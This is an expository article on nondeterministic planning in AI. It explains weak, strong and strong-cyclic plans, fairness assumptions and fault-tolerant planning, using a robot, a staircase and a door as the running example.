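# Strong and strong-cyclic plans: guarantees against failure when actions have uncertain outcomes

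## Planning when an action can turn out in several ways

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner works out in advance what an agent should do to reach a goal. The agent may be a robot, a spacecraft or software that shops online. The planner takes a model of the agent's world and returns a plan.

In the simplest version, classical planning, a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The goal is a condition that the last state must satisfy. The agent starts in a known state, and each action has exactly one result in any state where the agent can take it. A plan can therefore be a list of steps. The planner can predict the state after each step, so the agent doesn't need to check it while carrying out the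 plan.

Most real actions can have more than one result. For example, a gripper may drop the block, or a payment may fail. A planner must then predict several possible states after each step, so a plain list of actions is usually not enough.

### A robot, a staircase and a door

Suppose a robot has to carry a sample from lab L to lab B. It can take the stairs, where it will either reach B or fall and break, leaving it unable to do anything more. It can also walk down a corridor to a shut door. Pushing the door either opens it or leaves it shut with the robot still in front of it. Once the door is open, the robot can cross into B. In a variant of the example, a porter stands at the door and always opens it when asked.

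| State | Situation | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | in lab L (start) | stairs | B or X |
| L | in lab L (start) | walk | D |
| D | at the shut door | push | O or D |
| D | at the shut door | porter (variant only) | O |
| O | at the open door | cross | B |
| B | in lab B (goal) | none needed | |
| X | robot broken | none possible | |

The list "walk, push, cross" works if the first push opens the door. If it doesn't, the robot is still in D and can't cross, because "cross" needs an open door. Adding a second push doesn't help, because when the first push succeeds the robot is in O, where the model has no "push" action, and the list fails at its third step. Longer lists have the same problem. A list that always works exists only in the variant. That list is "walk, porter, cross", and it works because each of its three actions has only one result.

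The robot's plan has to let it check the door, so that it pushes while the door is shut and crosses once the door is open. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) conclude more generally in their textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* that when an action can have several results, a plan has to contain conditions that the agent checks during execution.

Ghallab and colleagues point out that it often makes sense for a designer to model only the nominal case, in which nothing fails, and to monitor execution and plan again when something does. This keeps the model much simpler. It would work well enough for the door, because a robot that has pushed without success can always make a new plan from D, but it would work badly for the stairs, because once the robot is in X there is no new plan to make. The textbook also lists actions that have no nominal case, such as the throw of a die, a reading from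 a robot's sensor, or a customer's choice between cash and credit card.

### The formal task

Planning of this kind goes by the name of fully observable nondeterministic planning, or FOND planning. "Nondeterministic" means that an action may have several results, and "fully observable" that the agent always sees which state it has ended up in. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2024), in *PRP Rebooted*, define a FOND task by four components, written here as (V, s₀, G, A):

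- V is a finite set of variables, each with finitely many possible values. A state gives a value to every variable.
- s₀ is the initial state.
- G, the goal, gives values to some of the variables. Every state that agrees with G is a goal state.
- A is a finite set of actions. Each action a consists of a precondition Pre(a), which gives the values that some variables must have before the agent can take a, and a non-empty set Eff(a) of outcomes. Exactly one of these outcomes occurs when the agent executes a.

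An outcome o lists only what changes. The state after it, written s ⊕ o, takes its values from o wherever o gives one and from the old state s everywhere else. The set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s is therefore

γ(s, a) = { s ⊕ o : o ∈ Eff(a) }.

Classical planning is the special case in which every Eff(a) has a single member.

For the robot, one variable with the five values L, D, O, B and X is enough. A more realistic model would have separate variables for the robot's position and the door. A successful push would then only set "door = open" and leave the position unchanged. The goal "position = B" would cover two states, one with the door open (the robot came by the corridor) and one with it shut (the robot came by the stairs). Separate variables also make it possible to write down large tasks. Just thirty yes-or-no variables can describe more than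 a billion states, which would be far too many to write out in a table.

Notation differs between works, but the differences are mostly harmless. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) treats an uncertain action as a set of ordinary deterministic actions that share their preconditions. "Push" is then a set of two actions, one that opens the door and one that changes nothing. The agent can choose to push, but it can't choose which of the two actions occurs.

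A practical difficulty is that the list of outcomes can get long. Nau (2025), in *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, notes that if an action can produce any combination of k separate effects, its description needs 2ᵏ outcomes. For example, a delivery that may or may not spill the sample, scratch the wall and drain the battery has eight possible outcomes.

An action's outcome can be uncertain because the planner lacks information, not only because of chance. In the textbook's example, a harbour stores cargo in one of two parking areas or, if neither has room, in a transit area. The action "park" has three outcomes because the planner cannot know beforehand which areas other crews have filled. Ghallab and colleagues remark that it is sometimes useful to treat an outcome as nondeterministic whenever it depends on something the agent does not know. The table has the same entry for "push" whether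 the robot's door is stiff, so that each push has some chance of success, or locked, so that every push fails.

### Policies and executions

The form that a plan takes in this setting is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state it covers. Formally it is a partial function from states to actions, where the action must be one that the agent can take in that state. "Partial" means that the rule may leave out states, for instance those the agent will never visit. Three policies for the robot are worth having names for:

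- the stairs policy: in L, stairs;
- the pushing policy: in L, walk; in D, push; in O, cross;
- the porter policy (variant only): in L, walk; in D, porter; in O, cross.

To carry out a policy, the agent observes the current state, takes the action the policy gives for it, and repeats these steps until it reaches a state the policy does not cover. An execution is one possible record of this process, a sequence that alternates between states and actions, with each action followed by one of the states it can lead to. The porter policy has one execution from L. The stairs policy has two, which end in B and in X. The pushing policy has infinitely many, because the door may open on the first push, the second, or any later one, and there is one more execution in which it never opens and the robot pushes forever. Whether the pushing policy counts as a solution depends on how one treats that last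 execution.

A policy is closed if it covers every non-goal state that the agent can reach by following it from the start. The agent then always has an instruction unless it is in a goal state. The pushing and porter policies are closed. The stairs policy is not, because it can lead to X, where it has no action to prescribe.

A closed policy can still fail, and whether a policy is closed depends on how the modeller writes the task. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, assume that every state has at least one available action. Under that convention, the broken robot would have an idle action that leaves it in X. Adding "in X, idle" to the stairs policy would make it closed, but the robot would still be broken. A guarantee of success must therefore also require something about the goal.

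A policy in this sense also has no memory, since the action depends only on the current state. It cannot express Nau's instruction to try a door twice and then go to another door if the first is still shut. The state is the same after the first failure and the second, so the policy must prescribe the same action both times. To allow such instructions, the modeller can add a variable that counts the attempts, or the definition can let the action depend on the whole history, as Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) do in *FONDANT* before turning to the memoryless case.

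### Dead ends and bad states

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions and outcomes reaches the goal. In the example, only X is a dead end. A state is not a dead end if the agent could reach the goal from it by luck, even if the agent has no safe action there. For example, if the robot could not choose "walk", L would still not be a dead end, because the stairs might work, but no policy could guarantee that the robot arrives.

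A bad state is one that the plan must never enter, even if the agent could still reach the goal from it. Schmalz and Jain use the term "fail state" and give the example of a self-driving car, which must never crash into a wall. The tasks they study have no goal, so a policy succeeds if it avoids the fail states forever.

A state can be both a dead end and bad, but it can also be only one of the two. The robot's owner would presumably declare X bad, which makes it both. If the floor in front of the door belongs to a fire exit that has to stay clear, D is a bad state, but the robot can still reach B with a push and a step, so D is not a dead end. Conversely, a robot that has parked itself in a corner with a flat battery is in a dead end, but its owner may not mind much. A planner can in principle find dead ends by itself because they follow from the model, but somebody has to specify which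 states are bad, since that is a judgement about what matters.

### Outcomes without probabilities

A FOND task lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. A staircase that breaks one robot in two has the same line in the table as one that breaks one in a million. Likewise, a door that opens on average once in two pushes has the same line as one that opens once in a hundred.

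If each push worked with a fixed probability p, independently of the others, the robot would need 1/p pushes on average: two for the first door and a hundred for the second. Without p, this average cannot be computed. For this reason, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) leave out expected cost when they study the cost of undoing an action in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*. They note that adding probabilities would move the problem towards stochastic shortest-path planning, where the aim is to reach the goal at the lowest expected cost.

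That leaves the lowest and highest costs of a successful execution. If each action costs 1, the porter policy always costs 3, while the pushing policy costs at least 3 and has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues find the same difference for a shopping agent that has placed an order and wants the item back in its cart. If the item has already shipped, the lowest possible cost is 12, including 10 for the return. The highest cost is unbounded because putting the item back in the cart can fail any number of times.

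In exchange, nobody has to know the probabilities. Nau writes that one might plan without them because they may not be available or because one may want a policy that works for all possible outcomes. The second reason can hold even when good estimates exist. For example, the porter policy gets the sample to lab B whatever the probabilities are at the stairs and the door, so it still works if someone estimates them wrongly.

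The method cannot weigh a small risk of failure against a large saving in effort. If the stairs break one robot in a million and the door takes a hundred pushes, most people would send the robot up the stairs, but a planner that works from the table alone has no basis for choosing them. Planning without probabilities suits cases where the odds are unknown or a single failure is intolerable. In other cases, it ignores useful information.

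### What a guarantee has to specify

The question "Will the robot get there?" is therefore too vague, partly because it doesn't specify which guarantee is meant. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) define three in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*. A weak plan, like the stairs policy, can succeed. A strong plan, like the porter policy, succeeds in a bounded number of steps whatever happens. A strong-cyclic plan, like the pushing policy, may loop, but the goal always remains reachable.

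The choice of plan depends on what one is willing to assume about how outcomes are determined. Aminof and colleagues match weak plans with a cooperative environment, strong-cyclic plans with a fair one, and strong plans with an adversarial one. In a fair environment, a door that the robot keeps pushing must eventually open. This assumption is reasonable for a stiff door but false for a locked one, where the policy of pushing until the door opens fails.

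Ghallab and colleagues describe three families of methods for finding a policy: searching graphs that branch on both the agent's choices and the outcomes, computing on whole sets of states at once, and translating the task into a series of classical planning problems. Their speeds differ greatly from one task to another. Deciding whether a strong plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, as Aminof and colleagues note, so on the hardest tasks the running time of any algorithm grows exponentially with the length of the task's description.

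Finally, every guarantee is relative to a model. Ghallab and colleagues concede that even a model with all six results of a die is incomplete, since the die may roll off the board. The robot's table doesn't include the case where the porter has gone to lunch. In that case, the porter policy, which is the safest of the three under the model, leaves the robot at a shut door.

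## Choosing a guarantee: weak, strong and strong-cyclic plans

One can draw all the executions of a policy as a single graph. Its nodes are the states that the agent can reach by following the policy, and an arrow leads from one state to another if the policy's action in the first can produce the second. A state with no outgoing arrow is terminal, which means that the execution ends there. The agent stops when it reaches the goal, so goal states are terminal. Baral, Eiter and Zhao (2005), in *Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning*, define the three guarantees on this graph:

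- A policy is a weak plan if at least one path from the start ends in a goal state.
- It is a strong plan if the graph has no cycles and every terminal state is a goal state.
- It is a strong-cyclic plan if every terminal state is a goal state and a path leads from every state in the graph to a terminal state.

The robot's three policies come out as follows:

| Policy | Terminal states | Cycle | Weak | Strong-cyclic | Strong |
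|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stairs | B and X | none | yes | no | no |
| pushing | B | D to D | yes | yes | no |
| porter (variant only) | B | none | yes | yes | yes |

Without the porter, the robot has no strong plan, because its only alternative to the stairs is the door, and any push on the door may fail.

The loop in a strong-cyclic plan can pass through several states. In an example from Baral and colleagues, an action x takes the agent from state b to state c, and from c either to the goal or back to b. The only other action leads to a dead end. Repeating x is a strong-cyclic plan, and no strong plan exists.

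### Which guarantee implies which

Every strong plan is also strong-cyclic. A strong plan's graph is finite and has no cycles, so an agent following its arrows must reach a terminal state. Every terminal state in a strong plan is a goal state, so a path to the goal exists from every state in the graph. Every strong-cyclic plan is also a weak plan, because a path leads to the goal from every state in its graph, including the start. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the pushing and stairs policies show.

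An execution of a strong plan never revisits a state. Suppose one left a state s and later returned to it. The policy has no memory, so it would choose the same action in s as before, and the same outcomes could bring the agent back again. This could repeat forever, so some possible execution would never reach the goal, which a strong plan rules out. A strong plan therefore leaves each non-goal state at most once. If there are n such states, it needs at most n actions, whatever the outcomes.

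This argument assumes that the policy has no memory. With memory, the robot in the porter variant could push twice and ask the porter only if both pushes fail. It would then be in D up to three times and still reach B within five actions. If the state includes a count of the pushes, the three visits to D become three different states, and the graph again has no cycle.

### The same conditions in temporal logic

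Computation tree logic (CTL) is a formal language for statements about all the ways a system may develop. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004) use it in *Fault Tolerant Planning* to write the three definitions as short formulas. In these formulas, A means "on every path", E means "on some path", F ("finally") means "at some moment along the path", and G ("globally") means "at every moment along the path". G is also the name of the goal in a planning task, so the goal is written out as a word here.

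| Plan | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| weak | EF goal | on some path, the agent reaches the goal |
| strong | AF goal | on every path, the agent reaches the goal |
| strong-cyclic | AG EF goal | at every moment on every path, some continuation leads to the goal |

CTL describes infinite paths, but a successful execution is finite. Jensen and colleagues therefore let an execution repeat its last state forever, whether that is a goal state or one where the policy has no action. The stairs policy then has a path L, X, X, X and so on that never reaches the goal, so AF goal is false. AG EF goal is also false because nothing leads from X to the goal. The pushing policy has a path L, D, D, D and so on, which also makes AF goal false. But AG EF goal is true, because at every moment on that path the next push might open the door, and once the robot is in B it is already at the goal.

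A strong plan guarantees success, while a strong-cyclic plan only keeps it possible. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) notes that a policy is strong-cyclic exactly when it reaches the goal on every fair execution, so under the fairness assumption a strong-cyclic plan also guarantees success.

*The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) describes the same three conditions using a game in which a hostile player and a friendly one choose the outcomes of the agent's actions. For a strong plan, the hostile player makes every choice, and for a weak plan, the friendly player does. For a strong-cyclic plan, the hostile player chooses first and can continue for any finite number of actions before the friendly player takes over. Under the pushing policy, the hostile player can keep the door shut for a thousand pushes, but the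 friendly player then opens it. Under the stairs policy, the hostile player can break the robot with one choice.

Pistore and Vardi show that other orders of play produce no further guarantees when the goal is simply to reach certain states, because nothing that happens after arrival matters. If the friendly player starts, it can go straight to the goal whenever any path leads there, so the plan only needs to be weak. If the hostile player starts and the friendly player gets a turn later, the plan must be strong-cyclic. If the friendly player never gets a turn, the plan must be strong.

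Goals about what happens over time allow more degrees of guarantee, and Pistore and Vardi count eight. In one of their examples, the goal is to build a tower of blocks and keep it standing on a table that may get bumped. The plan's success then also depends on who chooses the outcomes after the tower is built.

### How the three definitions arose

In *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998) defined plans that reach the goal whatever the outcomes of their actions, and gave a procedure that finds such a plan whenever one exists. Later that year they published *Automatic OBDD-Based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains* (an OBDD is a compact graph that represents a large set of states). Its planner looks for a plan with a full guarantee and, if there is none, produces a trial-and-error plan, such as trying to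 pick up a block until it works. The paper states in words that a trial-and-error plan succeeds provided that, if the repetition can end, that possibility is not ignored forever.

Daniele, Traverso and Vardi (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, defined this informal idea in temporal logic and extended their approach to strong and weak plans. Cimatti and colleagues (2003) then treated all three kinds of plan together, gave an algorithm for each, and proved the algorithms correct and complete. The strong-cyclic plan has since become the usual target, and D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018) call it arguably the de facto solution concept for FOND planning.

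### Plans that tolerate a limited number of faults

Jensen and colleagues sought a middle ground between a plan that may fail at its first step and one that withstands every combination of outcomes. They observed that uncertainty about real actions often comes from rare errors in actions that otherwise have a single result, and that normally no action is certain to succeed. If every action can fail any number of times, often no strong plan exists. But people accept systems that survive only a few failures. A twin-engined aircraft, for example, can recover from losing one engine, though perhaps not both.

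k-fault-tolerant planning divides the outcomes of each action into one intended outcome and any number of faults. A plan is k-fault-tolerant if it reaches the goal in every execution with at most k faults. An enlarged model adds a fault counter f to each state s. An intended outcome leads from (s, f) to (s′, f), and a fault leads to (s′, f + 1). The enlarged model includes faults only while f is less than k. A k-fault-tolerant plan is then a strong plan for the enlarged model, so a planner that finds strong plans can find it.

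For the robot, the fall on the stairs and the push that leaves the door shut are faults. The stairs policy works only if no fault occurs. The pushing policy tolerates any number of faults and needs at most 3 + k actions if k faults occur.

Domshlak's *Fault Tolerant Planning* (2013) gives an example in which each additional fault requires a different plan. A robot has to drive from place 1 to place 5. The roads from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 3 are safe. On any other road it may get a flat tyre, at either the start or the end of the road, and it must change the tyre before driving on. It starts without a spare, but places 2 and 3 have one each.

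| Faults tolerated | Plan | Actions if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | drive 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 1 | the same, but pick up the spare at 3 | 4 |
| 2 | fetch the spare at 2, return to 1, pick up the other at 3, drive on to 4 and 5 | 7 |

The robot has only two spares, so three flats can strand it whatever it does. No plan therefore tolerates three faults, and neither a strong nor a strong-cyclic plan exists. A planner that looked only for those two kinds of plan would return nothing, although the plan in the last row is clearly better than the one in the first.

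Domshlak also tested the idea on thirty random grids with ten spare tyres each. Only one grid had a strong plan, and cyclic plans did not help with the others. For every grid, the planners could find a plan that works if nothing fails, and for many they also found plans that tolerate one or more faults.

Tolerating even one fault can be hard. Jensen and colleagues tried their method on a model of Deep Space One, a NASA spacecraft. They could include only two of the four errors in the original model, because the craft's electrical system had too little redundancy for a plan to recover from the other two.

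Every strong plan is k-fault-tolerant for every k. Jensen and colleagues regard fault tolerance as weaker than strong-cyclicity too, but this isn't always true. If a policy's intended outcomes form a loop that only a fault can break, the policy can be strong-cyclic and still never reach the goal when no faults occur. Such models are odd, and without such loops a strong-cyclic plan tolerates any finite number of faults.

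A more serious weakness is that a plan may rely on the limit on faults. Suppose the robot could walk back to lab L from the door. Under a plan that tolerates one fault, it could then push the door once and, if the door stayed shut, go back and take the stairs. This plan would be valid because the model doesn't include a second fault, so once the door has stayed shut, a fall is impossible in the model.

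Domshlak offers a partial remedy. He proves that if a k-fault-tolerant plan exists and every action has at least one fault-free outcome, there is also a k-fault-tolerant plan that ignores the fault count. An action planned for a state reached after fewer faults has to withstand more future faults, so it also works if the state is reached after more faults. In his example, which resembles the door and the stairs, the agent then keeps retrying the safe action, and the plan becomes strong-cyclic. This doesn't help once the resources are gone, so the robot that picked up one spare still drives on without any after its first flat.

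### Deciding which guarantee to require

The choice depends on what a failure would cost and on why actions fail. The following steps cover most cases:

1. Put everything that can run out into the state, including time, battery charge and spare parts. Suppose the sample spoils after ten actions. With a variable that counts actions, no state can occur twice, so every strong-cyclic plan is also strong. The pushing policy no longer qualifies, because the door may still be shut when the time is up.

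2. Check whether the agent could end up in a dead end or a bad state. If it can't, or if ending up there costs little, a weak plan with replanning is acceptable. Bertoli, Cimatti and Traverso (2003), in *Interleaving Execution and Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, built a planner that alternates between planning and acting. It stops either at the goal or when there is no longer any chance of finding a plan.

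3. If dead ends matter, look for a strong-cyclic plan. Retries are acceptable if each has a fresh chance of success and nobody minds how many it takes. A gripper that sometimes drops a block probably meets both conditions.

4. Require a strong plan if one cause could defeat every retry, if an opponent influences the outcomes, or if there has to be a firm limit on the number of steps. A door that may be locked is an example of the first case, so the robot then needs the porter.

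5. If there is no strong plan, choose the number of faults to tolerate. Suppose a task takes ten actions, each of which fails independently one time in a hundred. Then about 9.6 per cent of runs contain at least one fault, but only about 0.4 per cent contain two or more, so tolerating a single fault removes most of the risk. The calculation is useless if faults share a cause, such as contaminated fuel that stops both engines of an aircraft.

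The last two methods of coping with failure can also be combined. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* studies tasks where the likelihood of each fault is known. Accounting for every possible error slows planners badly because it greatly increases the number of reachable states. Planning for a limited number of faults and replanning during execution can give near-optimal results.

Sometimes no plan can tolerate even one fault. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* offers an "optimistic" algorithm that produces plausible plans in some domains where no strong or strong-cyclic plan exists. Another option is a best-effort policy, which no other policy improves on across all the ways the environment might behave. Neither option makes the stairs safe. If the door is locked and the porter is away, the owner has to decide whether the sample is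 worth risking the robot.

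## Checking that repeated attempts will eventually succeed

The pushing policy gets the robot to lab B only if the door eventually opens. The FOND task doesn't determine whether it will, but under the fairness assumption, repeated pushing eventually opens it.

An infinite execution is fair if it meets one condition: whenever the agent takes an action a in a state s infinitely often, each of the states in γ(s, a) follows infinitely often. The fairness assumption is the claim that every infinite execution the world produces is fair. In *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin write the condition in linear temporal logic, a language for describing single executions. With GF for "infinitely often" and X for "at the next moment", it reads, for every state s, action a and possible next state s′:

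GF(s ∧ a) → GF(s ∧ a ∧ X s′)

The assumption excludes the execution in which the robot pushes in D forever, because O never follows.

No observation can refute the assumption. Even a million failed pushes are compatible with it, because the next push may still open the door. Support for the assumption has to come from knowledge of the door.

### Why the condition mentions the state

D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018), in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, use a two-coin example to show that a simpler condition is too weak. This condition requires every action taken infinitely often to produce each of its outcomes infinitely often, regardless of the states in which those outcomes occur. In the example, an agent wants both coins to show heads. Its strong-cyclic plan is to pick up both coins, flip coin 1, flip coin 2, and start again if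 it hasn't succeeded.

Suppose that coin 1 lands heads and coin 2 lands tails in every odd round, and the reverse happens in every even round. Each coin lands both ways infinitely often, but the agent never gets two heads. The state-based fairness condition excludes this pattern because coin 2 always lands tails when coin 1 already shows heads, although heads is also possible in that state. Assuming fairness therefore also means assuming that failures are not coordinated in this way.

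### Where the guarantee depends on fairness

D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that a strong-cyclic plan reaches the goal in every fair execution. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a fair execution never reaches the goal. It must be infinite, because a strong-cyclic plan stops only at the goal.
2. The task has finitely many states, so some state s occurs infinitely often.
3. The plan is strong-cyclic, so a path s, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ leads from s to a goal state sₙ under the policy.
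4. The policy has no memory, so the agent takes the same action each time it is in s. By fairness, s₁ also occurs infinitely often.
5. The same reasoning applies to s₂ and to every later state on the path, including the goal. This contradicts step 1.

Fairness enters at every step along the path. Without it, the path remains possible but the agent may never follow it.

They also prove that, conversely, a policy is strong-cyclic if it reaches the goal in every fair execution. If it weren't strong-cyclic, the agent could reach a state from which the policy has no path to the goal, and a fair execution could continue from there without ever reaching it.

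Fairness can't make an unsafe policy safe, because entering a fail state takes only finitely many steps and any finite execution can continue fairly. Schmalz and Jain still use the fairness assumption as a mathematical device. They add an imaginary goal to the possible outcomes of every action outside the fail states, and make each fail state a trap. A policy then reaches the imaginary goal under fairness exactly when it avoids the fail states, so a planner for strong-cyclic plans can solve tasks that require avoiding fail states as well as tasks that require reaching a goal.

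### Success with probability 1

It is reasonable to assume fairness if each outcome has a fixed positive probability that depends only on the state and the action. Let p be the smallest of these probabilities, and let n be the number of non-goal states the agent can reach under a strong-cyclic plan.

From each of those states, some path of at most n steps leads to the goal. The agent follows it with probability at least pⁿ, so the chance that it has not reached the goal after n steps is at most 1 − pⁿ. The same bound applies to the next n steps, whatever state the agent is in by then. The chance that it has not reached the goal after kn steps is therefore at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows. So the plan reaches the goal with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is at most n/pⁿ.

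That bound can be very loose. If each push opens the door with probability 0.2, the pushing policy has n = 3 and p = 0.2, which gives a bound of 375 steps. The true mean is 7 steps: one to walk, an average of 5 to push, and one to cross.

To conclude that the plan succeeds with probability 1, it is enough to know that every outcome has a positive probability. The probabilities can even change, as long as each one never falls below some fixed positive number, whatever has happened before. Estimating the waiting time does require their values. If each push has a 0.2 chance of opening the door, the door is still shut after 20 pushes with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent. It takes 62 pushes to bring that probability below one in a million.

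### How retries fail

A locked door never opens, so the model lists an outcome that cannot occur. Suppose 5 per cent of doors are locked and the others open with chance 0.2 per push. After 20 failures, the chance that the robot is at a locked door has risen from 5 to about 82 per cent, but a robot following a memoryless policy still pushes again.

Failures with a common cause can mislead even if fairness holds in the long run. Say the door has an electric motor, and the power is off 5 per cent of the time, for hours at a stretch. The power always returns, so the door always opens eventually. But a robot that makes all its pushes within a few minutes fails about as often as it would if 5 per cent of doors were locked. A second door on the same circuit wouldn't help.

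An adversary, such as a person who holds the door shut whenever the robot pushes, can defeat any number of tries.

The number of tries may also be limited. If the battery lasts for ten pushes, the robot fails about 11 per cent of the time even at a fair door. Canonaco and colleagues point out that fairness doesn't limit how many times an agent repeats a loop before leaving it. For plans that undo an action, they prove that the worst-case cost is finite exactly when the agent can't enter a loop. Their shopping agent can undo an attempt to add an item to the cart with one further action, whatever the attempt's outcome. They suggest that an agent might ask a person for approval before taking actions whose reversal cost has no acceptable limit, such as placing an order.

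Wear is harder to notice, because every try can have a real chance of success and the robot may still never get through. Suppose each push bends the handle a little, so that the first push succeeds with chance 1/4, the second with chance 1/9, the third with chance 1/16, and so on. Given that all earlier pushes failed, push number k succeeds with chance 1/(k + 1)². The chance that the first k pushes all fail is

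(3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … × (1 − 1/(k + 1)²) = (k + 2) / (2(k + 1)).

Most factors in the product cancel because 1 − 1/m² equals (m − 1)(m + 1)/m². The product tends to 1/2 as k grows, so a robot has a 1/2 probability of pushing forever.

| Pushes | Door still shut: chance always 0.2 | Door still shut: 5% of doors locked | Door still shut: wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 81% | 75% |
| 5 | 33% | 36% | 58% |
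| 10 | 11% | 15% | 55% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 6.1% | 52% |
| no limit | 0% | 5% | 50% |

The worn door starts out as the best of the three, so a test of the first push would give no warning.

The robot can still succeed with probability 1 when its chances decline. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the door is still shut after k pushes with probability 1/(k + 1), which tends to 0, although the mean number of pushes is infinite. In general, if every try has a chance below 1 given that all earlier tries failed, eventual success has probability 1 exactly when the sum of these chances is infinite. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 0.64, so with those chances the robot might never open the door, even with unlimited pushes.

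A modeller who suspects wear can add a variable with a few levels of damage, ending in a broken handle. If the robot has no other way through, the broken handle is a dead end, so endless pushing no longer counts as a strong-cyclic plan.

### Two kinds of fairness

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin call the condition defined above state-action fairness. They distinguish it from stochastic fairness, under which each outcome occurs with some positive, possibly unknown probability, and a policy only has to succeed with probability 1.

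The distinction makes no difference for policies with finite memory if the goal is only to reach certain states, but it can matter when the goal concerns the order of events. In their counterexample, restated here with rooms as states, an agent moves between a left, a middle and a right room. From the middle it may end up in either of the others, and from those it always returns to the middle. It has only one action, so it has no choice of policy. The goal is to be in the left room and again two steps later.

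Under stochastic fairness, the agent succeeds with probability 1, because each visit to the left room has the same positive chance of leading back there in two steps. Under state-action fairness, the agent might repeat the sequence left, middle, right, middle forever. This execution is fair because the agent leaves the middle in both directions infinitely often, but it never meets the goal.

Under stochastic fairness, an outcome sequence of any fixed length that gets infinitely many chances to occur will occur with probability 1. State-action fairness ensures this only for single outcomes. So a policy that works under state-action fairness also works under stochastic fairness, but the reverse is not always true.

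The result under state-action fairness can also change when a modeller adds memory to the state. Suppose the middle-room state records which room the agent came from. In the alternating execution, the agent comes from the left room infinitely often and never goes straight back. That execution is now unfair, so the policy counts as a solution, although the rooms haven't changed.

Three published algorithms contained this mistake, including one by De Giacomo and Rubin themselves. They combined the planning task with an automaton that tracks progress towards the goal. The automaton's memory strengthened the fairness assumption, so the algorithms could accept a policy that fails under state-action fairness in the original task. The same reduction is correct under stochastic fairness, which Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin consider better behaved. Stochastic fairness also fits dice and slippery grippers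 better. State-action fairness is the safer assumption when a hidden routine may determine the outcomes, such as a dispatcher who alternately sends the agent left and right.

### Declaring fairness for each action

Many tasks contain both fair and unfair actions, such as pushing a stiff door that will eventually open and pushing a guarded one that may not. A strong-cyclic planner treats both as fair, and a strong planner treats neither as fair. The planner FOND-SAT already let modellers label each action as fair or adversarial. *FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2022) also lets an action's fairness depend on conditions. It extends a conference paper, *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021).

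The modeller writes each fairness assumption as A/B, where A and B are disjoint sets of actions. The actions in A are then assumed to be fair in any execution that contains the actions in B only finitely often. If B is empty, the actions in A are fair without conditions. A policy is a solution if every execution that satisfies the assumptions reaches the goal. The solutions are exactly the strong plans if the modeller declares no assumptions, and exactly the strong-cyclic plans if the modeller declares every uncertain action fair without conditions.

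Conditions are useful when a model leaves out exact quantities. Suppose a robot removes blocks from a tower, and the model records only whether any blocks are left, so any removal might be the last. Repeated removals must eventually clear the tower, unless the robot keeps putting blocks back. The modeller can express this as {remove}/{add}.

Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate the effect of different fairness declarations with a small task. Action *a* leads from the start to one of two places. From either place, action *b* leads to the goal or back to the start. The agent has only one policy, which is guaranteed to reach the goal if *b* is fair without conditions. Success isn't guaranteed if only *a* is declared fair, because *b* may send the agent back every time. Nor is it guaranteed if *b* is declared fair on condition that the agent eventually stops taking *a*, because the agent takes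 *a* on every trip round the loop.

To test a policy, their procedure labels states from which the agent must eventually reach the goal:

1. Label every goal state.
2. If the policy's action in a state is fair, label the state as soon as one possible next state has a label.
3. If the action is not fair, label the state only when all its possible next states have labels. There must be at least one.
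4. Repeat until no further state qualifies. The policy is a solution exactly when every state the agent can reach has a label.

For an assumption A/B, the action in a state counts as fair if it belongs to A and every loop through the state that contains an action from B also contains a labelled state. The agent can't go round such a loop forever.

In the small task, if b is fair, the procedure labels the goal, then the two places, and then the start. If only a is fair, the procedure stops after labelling the goal, because it can label the two places only after the start, and the start only after one of the places.

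The planner FOND-ASP searches for a policy that passes this test. It uses answer set programming, in which a solver looks for a set of facts that satisfies logical rules. FOND-ASP finds a solution whenever one exists, but it lists every reachable state separately, and each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of these states. Rodriguez and colleagues compare its performance with that of other FOND planners and of tools that build controllers from temporal logic.

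The 2022 article adds two planners that can handle larger tasks but may miss a solution. It also corrects a subtle bug in the 2021 program's rules for which actions count as fair, so policies from the older version are worth checking with the corrected test.

### A checklist for retries

Before treating an action as fair, a modeller can ask the following questions:

1. Has the desired outcome occurred in this situation? Success at other doors is weak evidence if this one may be locked.
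2. What changes between one try and the next? A gripper meets the block at a slightly different angle each time. A program that sends the same wrong password gets the same refusal.
3. Could one cause defeat every try? If so, add it to the state, and give the agent a way to check it or a route that doesn't depend on it.
4. Does anyone benefit from the failures? If an opponent can influence the outcome, leave the action out of the fairness assumptions.
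5. Do the tries affect later chances? Look for a lower limit on the chance of success that holds however many tries have failed. If each failure does damage, include the damage in the model.
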